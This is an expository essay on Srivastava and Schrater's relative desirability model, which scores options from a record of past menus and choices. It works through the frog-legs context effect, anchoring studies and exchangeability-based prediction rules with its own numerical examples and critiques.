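# Learning what is desirable from a history of choices

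## The problem of learning what to want

Preference learning from a choice history is the problem of working out which options are worth choosing, given a record of what was on offer at each earlier choice and what the chooser took. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists study versions of it, and many of their methods use the record to infer values that the chooser already holds. *Rational inference of relative preferences* (Srivastava and Schrater, 2012) introduced a different approach, which *Learning What to Want* (Srivastava and Schrater, 2015) developed at greater length. Their relative desirability model uses the record to estimate how likely each option is to be the one to choose, without giving any option a fixed value.

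A diner who often eats out remembers the menus she has seen and what she ordered from each. A menu is the set of options available at one decision, and an option is anything she can choose, here a dish. She has no table giving the worth of each dish. In this example, she has seen salmon on fifteen menus and ordered it nine times, and has seen steak on twenty menus and ordered it five times. What can she conclude from this history?

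A diner's past choices are weaker evidence of what she wants than they seem. She chose salmon 60 percent of the time and steak 25 percent, but she may have ordered salmon because a friend urged her to, or because it was first on the menu. Srivastava and Schrater start from the assumption that a choice shows an option was acceptable in that situation, but not necessarily that the chooser thought it better than the rest. The two percentages may also come from different surroundings. If most of the steaks she was offered were in roadside cafés, where she has learned to avoid them, the low figure reflects steak in cafés and is poor evidence about the steakhouse she is in tonight. She can safely conclude only that she tended to choose salmon in places like the ones where she made those choices. To use that tonight, she has to judge how similar the steakhouse is to those places, and much of the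 model's mathematics deals with that judgement.

### Preferences that come before the choice

The standard account in economics avoids the difficulty by assuming that the diner already has preferences among dishes before she opens the menu. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) states two conditions that keep those preferences orderly. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent. They are transitive if preferring salmon to steak and steak to chicken means that she also prefers salmon to chicken. A utility function then assigns a number to each option so that the preferred option always has the higher number, and the diner chooses the option on the menu with the highest number. Utility is ordinal when only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2 and 1 for salmon, steak and chicken represent the same preferences as 300, 7 and 1.

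Revealed preference reverses this reasoning. An economist cannot see the diner's ranking, but sees her choose salmon when steak is available and infers that she ranks salmon higher. This inference requires her choices to be consistent across menus. Under the weak axiom of revealed preference, a diner who chooses salmon when steak is available must not choose steak on another evening when salmon is available. The economist Amartya Sen's condition α is simpler. It requires that a dish chosen from a menu still be chosen when other dishes are removed from the menu.

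None of this explains where the ranking came from. Srivastava and Schrater argue that reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its estimates after each reward, doesn't explain it either, because it assumes that the reward arrives as a number that already measures how good the outcome was. They grant that even an infant can recognize a painful injection, but their objection is stronger for options like careers or paintings, which are so far removed from bodily signals that a ready-made reward is hard to find.

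### A belief that moves with the evidence

The alternative needs Bayesian updating, which a small example with made-up figures can illustrate. The diner walks into an unfamiliar seafood restaurant and wonders whether the kitchen buys its fish fresh each morning. Based on other restaurants in the area, she puts the probability at 0.4. This is her prior, her belief before she sees new evidence. She then notices that the menu is handwritten and has today's date on it. In her experience, 60 percent of kitchens that buy fresh fish write such menus, and 10 percent of the others do. These two figures are likelihoods, the probabilities of the observation under each hypothesis.

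She multiplies each prior by its likelihood, which gives 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for fresh fish and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for the alternative. She then divides the first product by the sum of both to get her posterior, 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8, which is her belief after the evidence. The menu alone has raised her belief that the fish is fresh from 0.4 to 0.8, before she has tasted anything, and 0.8 becomes her prior for whatever she notices next.

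### The frog legs

In 1957 the decision theorists R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa published a story that depends on this kind of inference. As Srivastava and Schrater retell it, a diner offered salmon or steak picks salmon. When the waiter mentions that there are also frog legs tonight, the diner switches to steak. He doesn't want frog legs, but he had avoided steak only because he feared a poor cook would burn it, and a kitchen that cooks frog legs probably has a capable chef.

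Assigning each dish a fixed utility cannot reproduce these choices. Salmon's utility would have to be higher than steak's to explain the choice from the short menu and lower to explain the choice from the long one, and the utility of frog legs has no bearing on that comparison. Equal utilities for salmon and steak would permit either choice on either evening, but would not explain why frog legs make the difference. The diner also violates condition α by choosing steak from the three dishes but salmon when only steak and salmon are offered. Psychologists call this a context effect, because the preference between two options shifts when something else on the menu changes.

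An economist can defend utility theory against the story by replying that the dishes are badly described. "Steak from a good chef" and "steak from a bad chef" are different things to eat, and each can have its own fixed utility. Biologists have met the same issue. *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, a forum post about an article in *Biology Letters*, describes animals whose apparently irrational switches may come close to an optimal strategy, since the presence or absence of an alternative carries information. Srivastava and Schrater claim more than the story supports when they argue that even a utility depending on both the option and its context is impossible. They merge each option with its context into a single set of possibilities, and so lose the difference between contexts that they set out to represent. One can still assign one number to salmon on short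 menus and another to salmon on long ones.

Such a table doesn't show how its entries got there or what to enter for a menu that nobody has seen before. The model addresses this gap by using the menu to infer which remembered type of situation the diner is in, and then using what she chose in situations of that type. This changes what it means to be rational. Srivastava and Schrater call an agent Bayes-rational if the same history leads to the same preference, and by this definition the man who switched to steak did nothing irrational.

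### Preferences made on the spot

The idea that people construct their preferences as they go is older than the model, and much of it came from experiments on gambling. Slovic reviews many of these, including one he ran with Sarah Lichtenstein in a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The other gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5. The safer bet is worth (11 × 12 − 24) / 12 = 9 chips on average, and the long shot is worth (2 × 79 − 10 × 5) / 12 = 9 chips. Gamblers chose the two about equally often. Yet when they named a selling price for each bet, about 88 percent asked more for the long shot, as did 87 percent of those who had just chosen the safer bet.

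In 1990, Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested whether intransitive preferences explained such reversals by adding a sum of cash to the comparisons. They found that only 10 percent of the reversals involved intransitivity. In the other 90 percent, the ranking depended on whether the experimenter asked for a choice or a price, most often because people overpriced the long shot. Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering. The instability has limits, though, since he also reports that two teams of economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. It also differs from the frog-legs instability, because in the casino the method of asking changed while the options stayed the same. The relative desirability model works from menus and past choices, and does not represent the method of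 asking.

A closer precursor is *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003). The researchers showed 55 business students six products, asked whether they would buy each at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students in the top fifth of social security numbers offered about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered about $16. Although these amounts were arbitrary, students still ranked related products sensibly, with more than 95 percent valuing the keyboard above a cordless trackball. Ariely and colleagues explain this by precedent. Someone who has agreed to pay $25 for an average wine will price a better one above $25, and from then on appears to have settled tastes. On this view, people largely infer their valuations from their own earlier decisions.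 *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, also by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports studies in which people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it.

The size of the effect is disputed. In another experiment in the 2003 paper, people named the payment they would need to sit through an unpleasant noise. They asked for 60 cents on average after hearing a suggestion of 50 cents, and 40 cents after a suggestion of 10. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the experiment in *One swallow doesn't make a summer* and found a gap about half as large, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) replied that the rerun was too noisy to distinguish no effect from a sizable one, partly because nearly half the prices were 10 cents or less and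 had little room to fall. According to an abstract quoted in the blog post *Replicating anchoring effects*, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. The original figures probably overstate the effect in general, but this evidence falls well short of showing that people already have a set price in mind for each thing.

Srivastava and Schrater amend coherent arbitrariness by suggesting that first valuations only look arbitrary because each person has learned them from a different past. That would explain why two shoppers disagree about what a keyboard is worth, but it does much less to explain why their valuations follow their social security numbers, which have no obvious connection with anything either has bought.

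### Whose values the record is for

A choice record has two different uses. An agent can consult its own record to decide what to want next, as the diner does, or an observer can study someone else's record to learn what that person wants.

The diner herself is better placed in some ways, since she saw every menu and knows how every meal turned out. But she orders according to her conclusions, and each order becomes part of the history she learns from. Srivastava and Schrater note that, on their model, someone who once chose an option to please others will be more inclined to choose it again. An accident early in the history can keep reinforcing itself in this way.

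An observer who only watches doesn't set off such a loop, but usually sees less. A till receipt lists what the diner ate but not what she turned down, and the model can't be applied without the menus. Methods that infer another agent's utilities from its actions rely on assumptions about the form of those utilities to make up for the missing information. Srivastava and Schrater propose combining such methods with their own, so that the inference accounts for which options the agent has had the chance to see. Ariely and colleagues argue that if the price a person will pay changes with their social security number, it cannot reveal a "true" preference in any meaningful sense. So even with better data, an observer may predict a person's choices very well and still not know what would be good for that person.

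### What could count as evidence

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether the model is right, and none can replace another. Mathematical argument can establish what follows if an agent learns in this way, such as which histories would make the agent look as though it had a stable ranking all along. It can also show when an agent can ignore the order of its experiences and simply count them. It cannot establish whether any person or animal does learn like this.

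Fits to known findings show that the model could have produced the behaviour psychologists recorded. This is weaker support than it sounds, because whoever fits the model also chooses the chooser's past experience. Srivastava and Schrater acknowledge that each context effect depends on the background assumptions.

An experimenter who gives two groups different histories and then the same menu can attribute a difference in their choices to the histories. But several theories of learning may explain that difference equally well, unless they predict different results. Srivastava and Schrater give an example where the predictions differ. Suppose a diner switched from salmon to steak when the menu grew longer. On their account, he should go back to salmon when the short menu returns. On a rival account, he should stay with steak, because the longer menu taught him something lasting about the dishes.

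Inferring what other agents want from their choices tests the model as a tool for an observer. The model is useful for this if it predicts unseen choices better than a method with fixed utilities does, whether or not the people observed make their decisions by a similar calculation.

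## From remembered choices to a desirability score

The diner who ordered salmon from nine of fifteen menus and steak from five of twenty can't simply compare those totals, because she may have seen the two dishes on menus in different types of places. The relative desirability model therefore keeps a separate tally for each type of place. Suppose she has made twenty visits to roadside cafés and five to steakhouses.

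| | Cafés (20 visits) | Steakhouses (5 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Menus with salmon | 10 | 5 |
| Salmon orders | 8 | 1 |
| Menus with steak | 15 | 5 |
| Steak orders | 1 | 4 |

The totals are the same as before, but the tallies now show that she mostly orders salmon in cafés and steak in steakhouses. In the model, "café" and "steakhouse" are contexts, which are remembered types of situation that the diner recognizes by the dishes that tend to occur in them.

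### Three probabilities and a weighted average

The model needs three probabilities. In the notation, x is an option, c is a context, o is the menu in front of the diner, and the vertical bar means "given".

The desirability probability, p(r|x,c), is the probability of r, the event that option x is the one to choose in context c. The diner can estimate it from the option's win frequency, the share of its appearances in which she chose it. For salmon this is 8/10 = 0.8 in cafés and 1/5 = 0.2 in steakhouses. For steak it is 1/15, or about 0.07, in cafés and 4/5 = 0.8 in steakhouses.

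The observation probability, p(x|c), is how often option x appears in context c. Salmon was on half the café menus and steak on three quarters of them, which gives 0.5 and 0.75. Every steakhouse offered both, so both probabilities are 1 there.

The context posterior, p(c|o), is the probability she gives to each context after seeing tonight's menu. Suppose the menu lists six cuts of beef, so she gives a probability of 0.8 to being in a steakhouse and 0.2 to being in something more like a café.

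In 2015 Srivastava and Schrater combined the three into the desirability score:

R(x) = Σ_c p(r|x,c) p(x|c) p(c|o) / Σ_c p(x|c) p(c|o)

The symbol Σ_c means "add up over all remembered contexts". The formula has the form of a conditional probability. The probability that x is the one to choose, given that x is available, equals the probability of both divided by the probability that x is available. The numerator gives the probability of both. For each context, it multiplies how relevant the context is tonight by how often x appears there and by how often x was the one to choose, then adds up the results. The denominator is the same sum without the last factor.

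For salmon, the numerator is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.24 and the denominator is 0.5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.9, so the score is about 0.27. For steak, the numerator is 0.65 and the denominator is 0.95, so the score is about 0.68. She should order the steak, even though over her whole history she chose salmon far more often when she had the chance. If she had to score the dishes without seeing a menu, she could weight the contexts by her share of visits, 0.8 for cafés and 0.2 for steakhouses. The formula would then return 0.6 for salmon and 0.25 for steak, which are exactly her overall win frequencies. In this example, seeing the menu reverses the ranking because it moves weight from cafés to steakhouses.

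Since the score is a weighted average of win frequencies, it always lies between the lowest and the highest of them. A context where the option never appeared gets no weight, so it doesn't affect the score. A dish that she has never seen has no score, because both sums are zero. Srivastava and Schrater suggested in 2012 that describing options by their attributes could let preferences carry over to new ones, but they left this for future work.

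The scores for salmon and steak add up to 0.95. They need not add up to 1, because each option has its own denominator. The 2015 description of relative desirability as the probability of choosing one option from a set therefore doesn't quite fit, since those probabilities must add up to 1 across the menu. This doesn't affect the decision, because the agent takes the option with the highest score.

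The middle factor, p(x|c), is harder to justify. The context posterior already depends on the whole menu, including salmon, so multiplying by p(x|c) counts salmon's presence twice. Without this factor, salmon would score 0.32 and steak 0.65. The factor also doesn't measure how much evidence a context holds. The diner has seen salmon on ten café menus and only five steakhouse menus, yet the factor is 0.5 for cafés and 1 for steakhouses.

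The 2012 formula avoided the double counting because its context probabilities came only from earlier menus. But read literally, it rules out any effect of hearing about frog legs tonight on tonight's choice between salmon and steak, and Srivastava and Schrater wanted to explain that effect. Their worked example instead uses the diner's belief after he hears about the frog legs. The 2015 formula makes this dependence on the present menu explicit.

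### The best option or an acceptable one

The two versions also differ in what the agent remembers from each decision. In the 2012 version, it remembers a "pointer" that marks the best option in a context with a 1 and every other option with a 0. Srivastava (2012), in his doctoral dissertation, *A computational investigation of being in the world*, kept the memory this simple because an outsider can directly observe only which option someone took, and he thought a testable theory should rely on nothing more. He also cites recordings from monkeys offered pairs of juices, in which activity in the orbitofrontal cortex depended only on whether a juice was the preferred one in its pair.

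The dissertation adds a second kind of pointer, which marks the worst option instead of the best. This suits cases like a choice between electric shocks, where people may be tracking what to avoid. Srivastava leaves open how an agent decides which kind to use.

The 2012 account defines p(r|x,c) as 1 for the option the pointer marks and 0 for the rest, yet its frog-legs example uses 0.7 and 0.3. Srivastava and Schrater explain only that these figures come from the diner's past experiences. The dissertation's other examples suggest that the figures are proportions, because Srivastava counts choices out of ten there. An option that came out best on seven of ten occasions would get 0.7. On this reading, a pointer records one occasion and the probability summarizes many. The 2015 account makes this explicit. A single remembered decision marks each option with a 1 or a 0, and repeated decisions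 in the same context turn those marks into a proportion.

The larger change in 2015 was that an option only had to be acceptable, not the best, so several options could be desirable at once. For example, a diner might find both salmon and steak acceptable on nine out of ten visits to a good restaurant, giving each a desirability probability of 0.9. This would be impossible if only the single best dish counted on each visit, because the dishes' probabilities could then add up to no more than 1.

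The chooser no longer has to compare the dishes, but the record has to contain more information, because an order for salmon leaves open whether steak was acceptable too. Srivastava and Schrater say they count wins and losses, which in practice makes every dish she passed over a loss. A diner who would happily eat either dish but always orders the salmon because it is listed first has a tally of zero for steak, the same as someone who can't stand steak. If the history contains only menus and orders, with one order per menu, the 2015 version produces the same tallies as the 2012 one. To do better, the agent would need a separate memory of which other dishes would have been acceptable.

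### Recognizing a context from its menu

So far the context posterior has been a guess about a menu with a lot of beef on it. In 2012 Srivastava and Schrater gave a rule for calculating it. Let |X| be the number of options that exist altogether. An option is mismatched if it is on the menu but doesn't belong to the context, or belongs to the context but is missing from the menu. The likelihood of a menu in a given context is then

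p(o|c) = 1 − β × (number of mismatched options) / |X|

The number β sets the size of the penalty. All the demonstrations used β = 1, so the penalty for each mismatch is 1/|X|. Bayesian updating then combines this likelihood with the prior for each context, which reflects the menus encountered earlier.

The rule works better as a measure of similarity than as a true probability. Four dishes allow sixteen possible menus, counting the empty one, and the likelihoods of these menus in any context add up to 8 instead of 1. This doesn't affect the agent's comparisons between contexts, because the total is the same for every context and cancels out.

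A more serious problem is that dishes missing from both the menu and the context count as agreement. If only four dishes exist, a menu offering only salmon has a likelihood of 1/2 in a context that contains only steak. If a hundred dishes exist, the likelihood is 0.98, although the menu and context share no dishes. Raising β wouldn't fix this, because a menu that differs from the context on every dish has a likelihood of 1 − β, which is negative for any β above 1.

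The rule also requires the agent to know how many options exist, including ones it has never seen. Srivastava and Schrater concede that their agents keep statistics on every possible option, seen or unseen, which hardly seems more realistic than giving every option a utility. They reply that a brain probably approximates the calculation by sampling from memory, without holding the whole distribution.

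In 2015 they made recall depend on how many options a remembered context shares with the present menu. The agent is more likely to recall a context that shares more options, and a context that shares none has a similarity of zero. They present this as a generalization of case-based decision theory, which scores an action by its results in similar past cases. Their new formula for the context posterior adds up how typical each dish on the menu is of a context and multiplies the sum by that context's prior.

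Srivastava and Schrater left the exact form of p(x|c) open in the main text and put the details in a supporting file called "Details of the observation probability definition". A section of the dissertation with the same title gives the 2012 penalty, again with β = 1. If p(x|c) is 1 minus this mismatch penalty, an option that has never appeared in a context still gets 3/4 when there are four options in all. This conflicts with Srivastava's proof that the score can agree with a stable order of preference, where he takes the value to be zero. Zero makes more sense, because otherwise every café that didn't serve frog legs would count as evidence that frog legs are a bad choice.

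### The frog legs in numbers

Srivastava and Schrater describe two contexts for the frog-legs diner, who switches from salmon to steak. Cheap restaurants offer salmon and steak, and his desirability probabilities there are 0.7 for salmon and 0.3 for steak. Upscale restaurants also offer frog legs, and his probabilities there are 0.3 for salmon and 0.7 for steak. Salmon and steak appear in both contexts, so p(x|c) is always 1 for them and drops out of the formula.

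If p is the diner's probability of being in a cheap restaurant, salmon scores 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) and steak scores 0.3p + 0.7(1 − p). Steak scores higher whenever p is below one half. Srivastava and Schrater do not calculate p, although their menu likelihood makes it possible.

Their 2012 notation lists four dishes, one of which is on neither menu. Suppose the diner starts out thinking that cheap and upscale restaurants are equally likely. The three-dish menu has one mismatch with the cheap context, the frog legs, so its likelihood there is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. It matches the upscale context perfectly, so its likelihood there is 1. Multiplying each by the prior of 1/2 gives 3/8 and 4/8, and dividing by their sum gives 3/7 for cheap and 4/7 for upscale. The scores are

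R(salmon) = 0.7 × 3/7 + 0.3 × 4/7 = 0.471

R(steak) = 0.3 × 3/7 + 0.7 × 4/7 = 0.529

The diner orders steak, as in the story. Under the 2012 definition, which uses strict ones and zeros, the scores would be the context probabilities, 3/7 for salmon and 4/7 for steak, and he would still order steak.

For the two-dish menu, this calculation differs from the published one. Srivastava and Schrater give salmon 0.7 and steak 0.3 because they treat the cheap context as the only one that applies. Under their own likelihood, the short menu is still fairly compatible with an upscale restaurant, because it has only one mismatch. The context probabilities are 4/7 for cheap and 3/7 for upscale, so salmon scores 0.529 and steak 0.471. Salmon would score 0.7 only if the diner ruled out upscale restaurants altogether because the menu has no frog legs. By the same standard, the longer menu would rule out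 cheap restaurants and steak would score 0.7, but the published example doesn't apply that standard to the longer menu.

The reversal still occurs in the fuller calculation, but it is much weaker, with a gap of about six percentage points on each menu. It also depends on the diner's prior for a cheap restaurant. He chooses salmon from the short menu only if that prior is above 3/7, and steak from the long one only if it is below 4/7. If a hundred dishes exist instead of four, the penalty for each mismatch is only 0.01 and the prior has to lie between about 0.4975 and 0.5025, so a diner with any real opinion about the neighbourhood would order the same dish both times.

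The 2015 overlap rule causes a different problem. Suppose each dish on the menu counts as 1 if it belongs to a context and 0 if it doesn't. The two-dish menu then shares two dishes with both the cheap and upscale contexts, so it favors neither. With equal priors, salmon and steak tie at 0.5, and the model can't explain why the diner first preferred salmon. The three-dish menu shares two dishes with the cheap context and three with the upscale one, which gives probabilities of 2/5 and 3/5 and puts steak ahead. The model can still explain both choices if the diner's prior for cheap restaurants is between 0.5 and 0.6.

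Frog legs are informative because a poor kitchen is unlikely to cook them, but neither rule takes this into account. The 2012 penalty is the same for every mismatch, so an ordinary chicken dish in place of the frog legs would have influenced the diner just as much. The general framework of 2015 can account for the difference because it lets the agent learn how often each dish appears in each type of place.

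Suppose, with made-up figures, that frog legs are on 5 percent of cheap menus and 40 percent of upscale ones, while salmon and steak are on all of them. Seeing frog legs on a menu then multiplies the odds that the restaurant is upscale rather than cheap by eight, however many other dishes exist. Not seeing them is weaker evidence that the restaurant is cheap, since 95 percent of cheap menus and 60 percent of upscale ones lack them.

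The table gives the scores under each rule, starting from equal priors. It treats the two menus as belonging to separate evenings, because a diner who carried his belief over from the first menu would start the second with a different prior.

| How the diner judges the context | Two-dish menu: salmon, steak | Three-dish menu: salmon, steak |
|---|---|---|
| Only an exact match counts | 0.700, 0.300 | 0.300, 0.700 |
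| 2012 penalty, four dishes exist | 0.529, 0.471 | 0.471, 0.529 |
| 2012 penalty, a hundred dishes exist | 0.501, 0.499 | 0.499, 0.501 |
| Number of shared dishes | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.460, 0.540 |
| How often each place serves frog legs | 0.545, 0.455 | 0.344, 0.656 |

The last rule produces the reversal for any prior between about 0.39 and 0.89. It is much less sensitive to the prior than the other graded rules, and closer to the reasoning in the story. The formula for R(x) can therefore produce the frog-legs reversal, but how easily depends heavily on the menu likelihood, which Srivastava and Schrater treat as a detail to fill in.

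### Could a utility depend on the menu?

In 2012 Srivastava and Schrater presented their model as necessary because they believed they could prove that no utility function over options and contexts together was possible. The first part of their argument is sound. Let u(x,c) be the utility of option x in context c. Context matters only if it changes the order of some pair of options, since otherwise a plain utility u(x) would lead to the same choices. The frog-legs diner, for example, would need u(salmon, cheap) > u(steak, cheap) and u(salmon, upscale) < u(steak, upscale).

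They then observe that a context is just a collection of options. They infer that an option together with its context is too, and that it is part of the same overall set X, so they replace both contexts with X. The two requirements become u(salmon, X) > u(steak, X) and u(salmon, X) < u(steak, X), which contradict each other. They conclude that no such function exists and that decision theory must give up absolute utility.

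The contradiction comes entirely from the replacement. Before it, the two inequalities were about different contexts and could both be true. "Salmon, on the cheap menu" is an ordered pair of the option being evaluated and the menu it appears on. A function that takes the option and the menu as separate arguments can satisfy both inequalities, for example with u(salmon, cheap) = 0.7, u(steak, cheap) = 0.3, u(salmon, upscale) = 0.3 and u(steak, upscale) = 0.7.

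These numbers come from their own example. The desirability probability p(r|x,c) assigns a number to each option in each context where it appears, which is the kind of function they claimed to have ruled out. They can fairly reply that it records past choices rather than a quantity of satisfaction, but that difference in interpretation doesn't make the function impossible. The frog legs example does rule out a utility that ignores the menu. In 2015 Srivastava and Schrater made roughly this narrower claim, that such reversals are hard to reconcile with stable preferences attached to the options themselves.

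The error doesn't affect the formula for R(x), which never relied on the argument, but it does change the case for using the formula. If menu-dependent utilities were impossible, something like the model would have to be right. Since they are possible, the model is worth using only if it does something that a table of utilities can't.

One advantage of the model is that it needs fewer numbers than a full table, which has an entry for every option on every menu. Four dishes make eleven menus with at least two dishes, and these need 28 entries. Ten dishes make 1,013 such menus and need 5,110 entries. A full table can reproduce any pattern of choices, but it can't score a new menu. The model can, and it works from only a few contexts. For example, if four dishes exist and a restaurant offers only salmon and frog legs, the 2012 penalty gives this menu a likelihood of 1/2 in the cheap context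 and 3/4 in the upscale one. The context probabilities are then 2/5 and 3/5, and salmon scores 0.46. Frog legs score zero because all of the diner's past choices in upscale restaurants were salmon or steak. The model therefore predicts that he will order the salmon, although he has never seen this menu before.

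## Why counting choices can be enough

The diner's tallies show that she ordered steak on four of her five steakhouse visits, but not which visit was the exception. If she ordered salmon on the first visit and steak ever since, she may have settled on steak. If she ordered salmon on the latest visit, she may be getting tired of steak. The win frequency is 4/5 in both cases, so the desirability score is the same. An agent can safely forget the sequence of its choices only if that sequence doesn't help predict the next one.

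### When order makes no difference

If S stands for steak and F for fish, five sequences contain four steaks and one fish: FSSSS, SFSSS, SSFSS, SSSFS and SSSSF. The visits are exchangeable for the diner if she gives these five sequences the same probability, and does the same for the reorderings of any other sequence. In *Exchangeable choice functions*, Van Camp and de Cooman (2017) define exchangeability through bets. Someone who judges the visits exchangeable doesn't care whether a bet pays out for fish on the first visit or for fish on the last. She only needs to keep what they call the count vector, which here is four steaks and one fish.

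Even when visits are exchangeable, earlier ones can help predict later ones. Suppose the diner gives each of the five sequences with exactly one F a probability of 1/30 and gives SSSSS a probability of 1/6. After four steaks in a row, only SSSSS and SSSSF are still possible, and SSSSS is five times as likely. The probability of steak on the fifth visit is therefore 5/6 for her.

In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem about infinite exchangeable series. For two outcomes, the probability of any particular sequence of n visits with h steaks must take the form

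P(sequence) = ∫ p^h (1 − p)^(n − h) dμ(p), with p running from 0 to 1

Here p is a fixed rate of ordering steak and μ is a prior over the possible rates. The formula averages the probability of the sequence at each rate, weighted by the prior. If the diner judges an endless series of visits exchangeable, her probabilities will match those of someone trying to learn a hidden steak rate, even if she doesn't believe she has one.

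The theorem requires an infinite series. Suppose a diner will visit a restaurant exactly twice and plans to have cake once and ice cream once, with either order equally likely. Her two choices are exchangeable, but no prior over fixed rates fits them, because every fixed rate leaves some chance that she has the same dessert twice.

Even in an infinite series, exchangeability doesn't make the win frequency the right estimate. Suppose a diner is sure that her rate of ordering steak is either 0.8 or 0.2 and considers the two equally likely. If she orders steak on 600 of her first 1,000 visits, she will be practically certain that the rate is 0.8, and will predict steak with a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.6. She has used only the counts, but her prior gave a rate of 0.6 zero probability.

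### From counts to a prediction

The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson found a condition that removes most of this freedom, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap later developed a similar theory independently. Suppose a restaurant always offers salmon, steak and chicken. Under Johnson's condition, the probability that the diner's next order is salmon depends only on how often she has ordered salmon and how many orders she has placed. How her other orders divide between steak and chicken doesn't matter.

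Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, sets out what follows. He assumes that the visits are exchangeable, that every finite sequence has some positive probability, and that the visits aren't independent, since otherwise there would be nothing to learn. Together with Johnson's condition, these assumptions imply that the probability of outcome i is

(n_i + α_i) / (n + Σα)

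where n_i is the number of times outcome i has occurred, n is the total number of observations, and Σα is the sum of the α's for all outcomes.

The relative desirability model counts only wins and losses, and with two outcomes Johnson's condition adds nothing, because the number of losses is always the total minus the wins. The diner who believes in two possible rates satisfies the condition, yet she predicts 0.8 after 600 steaks in 1,000 visits. Deriving the same rule from wins and losses therefore requires another assumption, such as a prior over rates that is a Beta distribution, a standard family of curves between 0 and 1. The equivalent for more than two outcomes is the Dirichlet distribution.

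The α's represent what the agent expected before seeing any evidence. If they are 2 for salmon and 1 each for steak and chicken, the diner starts with a probability of 2/4 for salmon. After three salmon orders in ten visits, her estimate is (3 + 2) / (10 + 4), or about 0.36, which lies between the observed 0.3 and her initial 0.5. Wakker's *Decision-Principles to Justify Carnap's Updating Method* interprets Σα as a hypothetical sample size. Her prior counts for as much as four remembered orders, and a more reliable prior would count for more. Drawing from an urn gives the same predictions if it starts with two salmon balls, one steak ball and one chicken ball, and she returns each ball she draws along with another of the same kind. Carnap set every α to 1 in his 1950 book but relaxed this in later work.

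When every α is zero, the rule reduces to plain win frequencies. After a single salmon order, it gives salmon a probability of 1 and every other dish 0. An agent who judges its choices exchangeable and is certain after one order that the next will match must have been certain all along that every order would match. It would have considered a mixed record like the diner's impossible. So a plain win frequency can't be the prediction of an agent who judges its choices exchangeable and started with an open mind, although it gets close to such a prediction as the record grows.

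The difference matters most for options with short records. A dish that the diner chose the only time it appeared has a win frequency of 1, while a dish she chose 90 times out of 100 has a win frequency of 0.9. With an α of 1 each for winning and losing, the estimates become 2/3 (about 0.67) and 91/102 (about 0.89), so the familiar dish ranks higher. In 2015 Srivastava and Schrater gave their agent a prior over contexts but didn't specify a starting value for an option's desirability within a context.

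### Sharing evidence between contexts

The diner ordered salmon from eight of the ten café menus that offered it and one of the five steakhouse menus that did. If she judged all fifteen occasions exchangeable, she would pool them and get 9/15, or 0.6, for both kinds of place. If she kept the two records entirely separate, she would get 0.8 for cafés and 0.2 for steakhouses, and she could learn nothing about steakhouses from her café choices.

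De Finetti's partial exchangeability covers full pooling, no pooling, and everything in between. Reordering the diner's café visits among themselves, or her steakhouse visits among themselves, doesn't change the probability of the whole history, but swapping a café visit with a steakhouse visit may change it. A similar theorem then applies, with a separate unknown rate for each context and a joint prior over the rates. If the prior treats the rates as independent, choices in one context provide no information about the rate in another. If it requires the rates to be equal, the choices are fully pooled.

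Suppose she is about to visit her first bistro. She thinks salmon's win rate in any kind of place is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2, and that there is an 80 percent chance that bistros and cafés have the same rate. One salmon order in a café raises her probability of ordering salmon in the bistro from 0.5 to 0.608. Pooling the café and bistro records fully would have raised it to 0.68, and keeping them separate would have left it at 0.5.

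The café's influence fades as she visits more bistros. After five bistro visits with one salmon order, she puts the probability of ordering salmon in a bistro at 0.219, compared with 0.209 if she had never been to the café. Huttegger points out that the influence of similarity always fades this way under partial exchangeability. This is appropriate for two coins that merely look alike, but it may not be for a medical trial on men and women if some changing environmental factor keeps affecting both groups, because results from one group then remain relevant to the other.

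For such cases he derives a rule in which the influence is permanent. With two contexts, the probability of outcome i in context 1 is

(n_i1 + β n_i2 + α_i1) / (N_1 + β N_2 + Σα_1)

Here n_i1 and n_i2 are the number of times outcome i was observed in contexts 1 and 2, N_1 and N_2 are the total observations in each context, and Σα_1 is the sum of the α's for context 1. β is how much one observation in context 2 counts towards a prediction in context 1. This β is unrelated to the mismatch penalty in the 2012 menu likelihood.

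A constant β generally conflicts with partial exchangeability. Suppose the diner orders salmon in a steakhouse, then steak in a café, then steak in a steakhouse. The café order makes the final steak more likely. If she swaps the two steakhouse orders, so that steak comes first and salmon last, the café order makes the final salmon less likely. Huttegger therefore requires such swaps to leave the sequence's probability unchanged only when the dish ordered in the other context differs from both dishes being swapped.

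In the diner example, the outcomes are salmon, steak and "anything else", and every α equals 1. The rule without analogy gives salmon a probability of 2/8, or 0.25, in steakhouses. With β at 0.2, her café record raises this to (1 + 1.6 + 1) / (5 + 2 + 3) = 0.36. The café orders always affect the steakhouse estimate, which is a disadvantage if the two kinds of place are unrelated. If she visited both equally often forever and ordered salmon 80 percent of the time in cafés and 20 percent in steakhouses, the steakhouse estimate would settle at 0.3 instead of 0.2.

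The context posterior p(c|o), which Srivastava and Schrater describe as a "desirability transfer function", is different from β. The posterior is the diner's probability of being in each kind of place, while β measures how much her choices in one kind of place can inform her estimates for another. If she is certain that she is in a steakhouse, p(c|o) is zero for cafés and her café record has no effect on the score. Under Huttegger's rule, that record still raises her estimate for salmon to 0.36.

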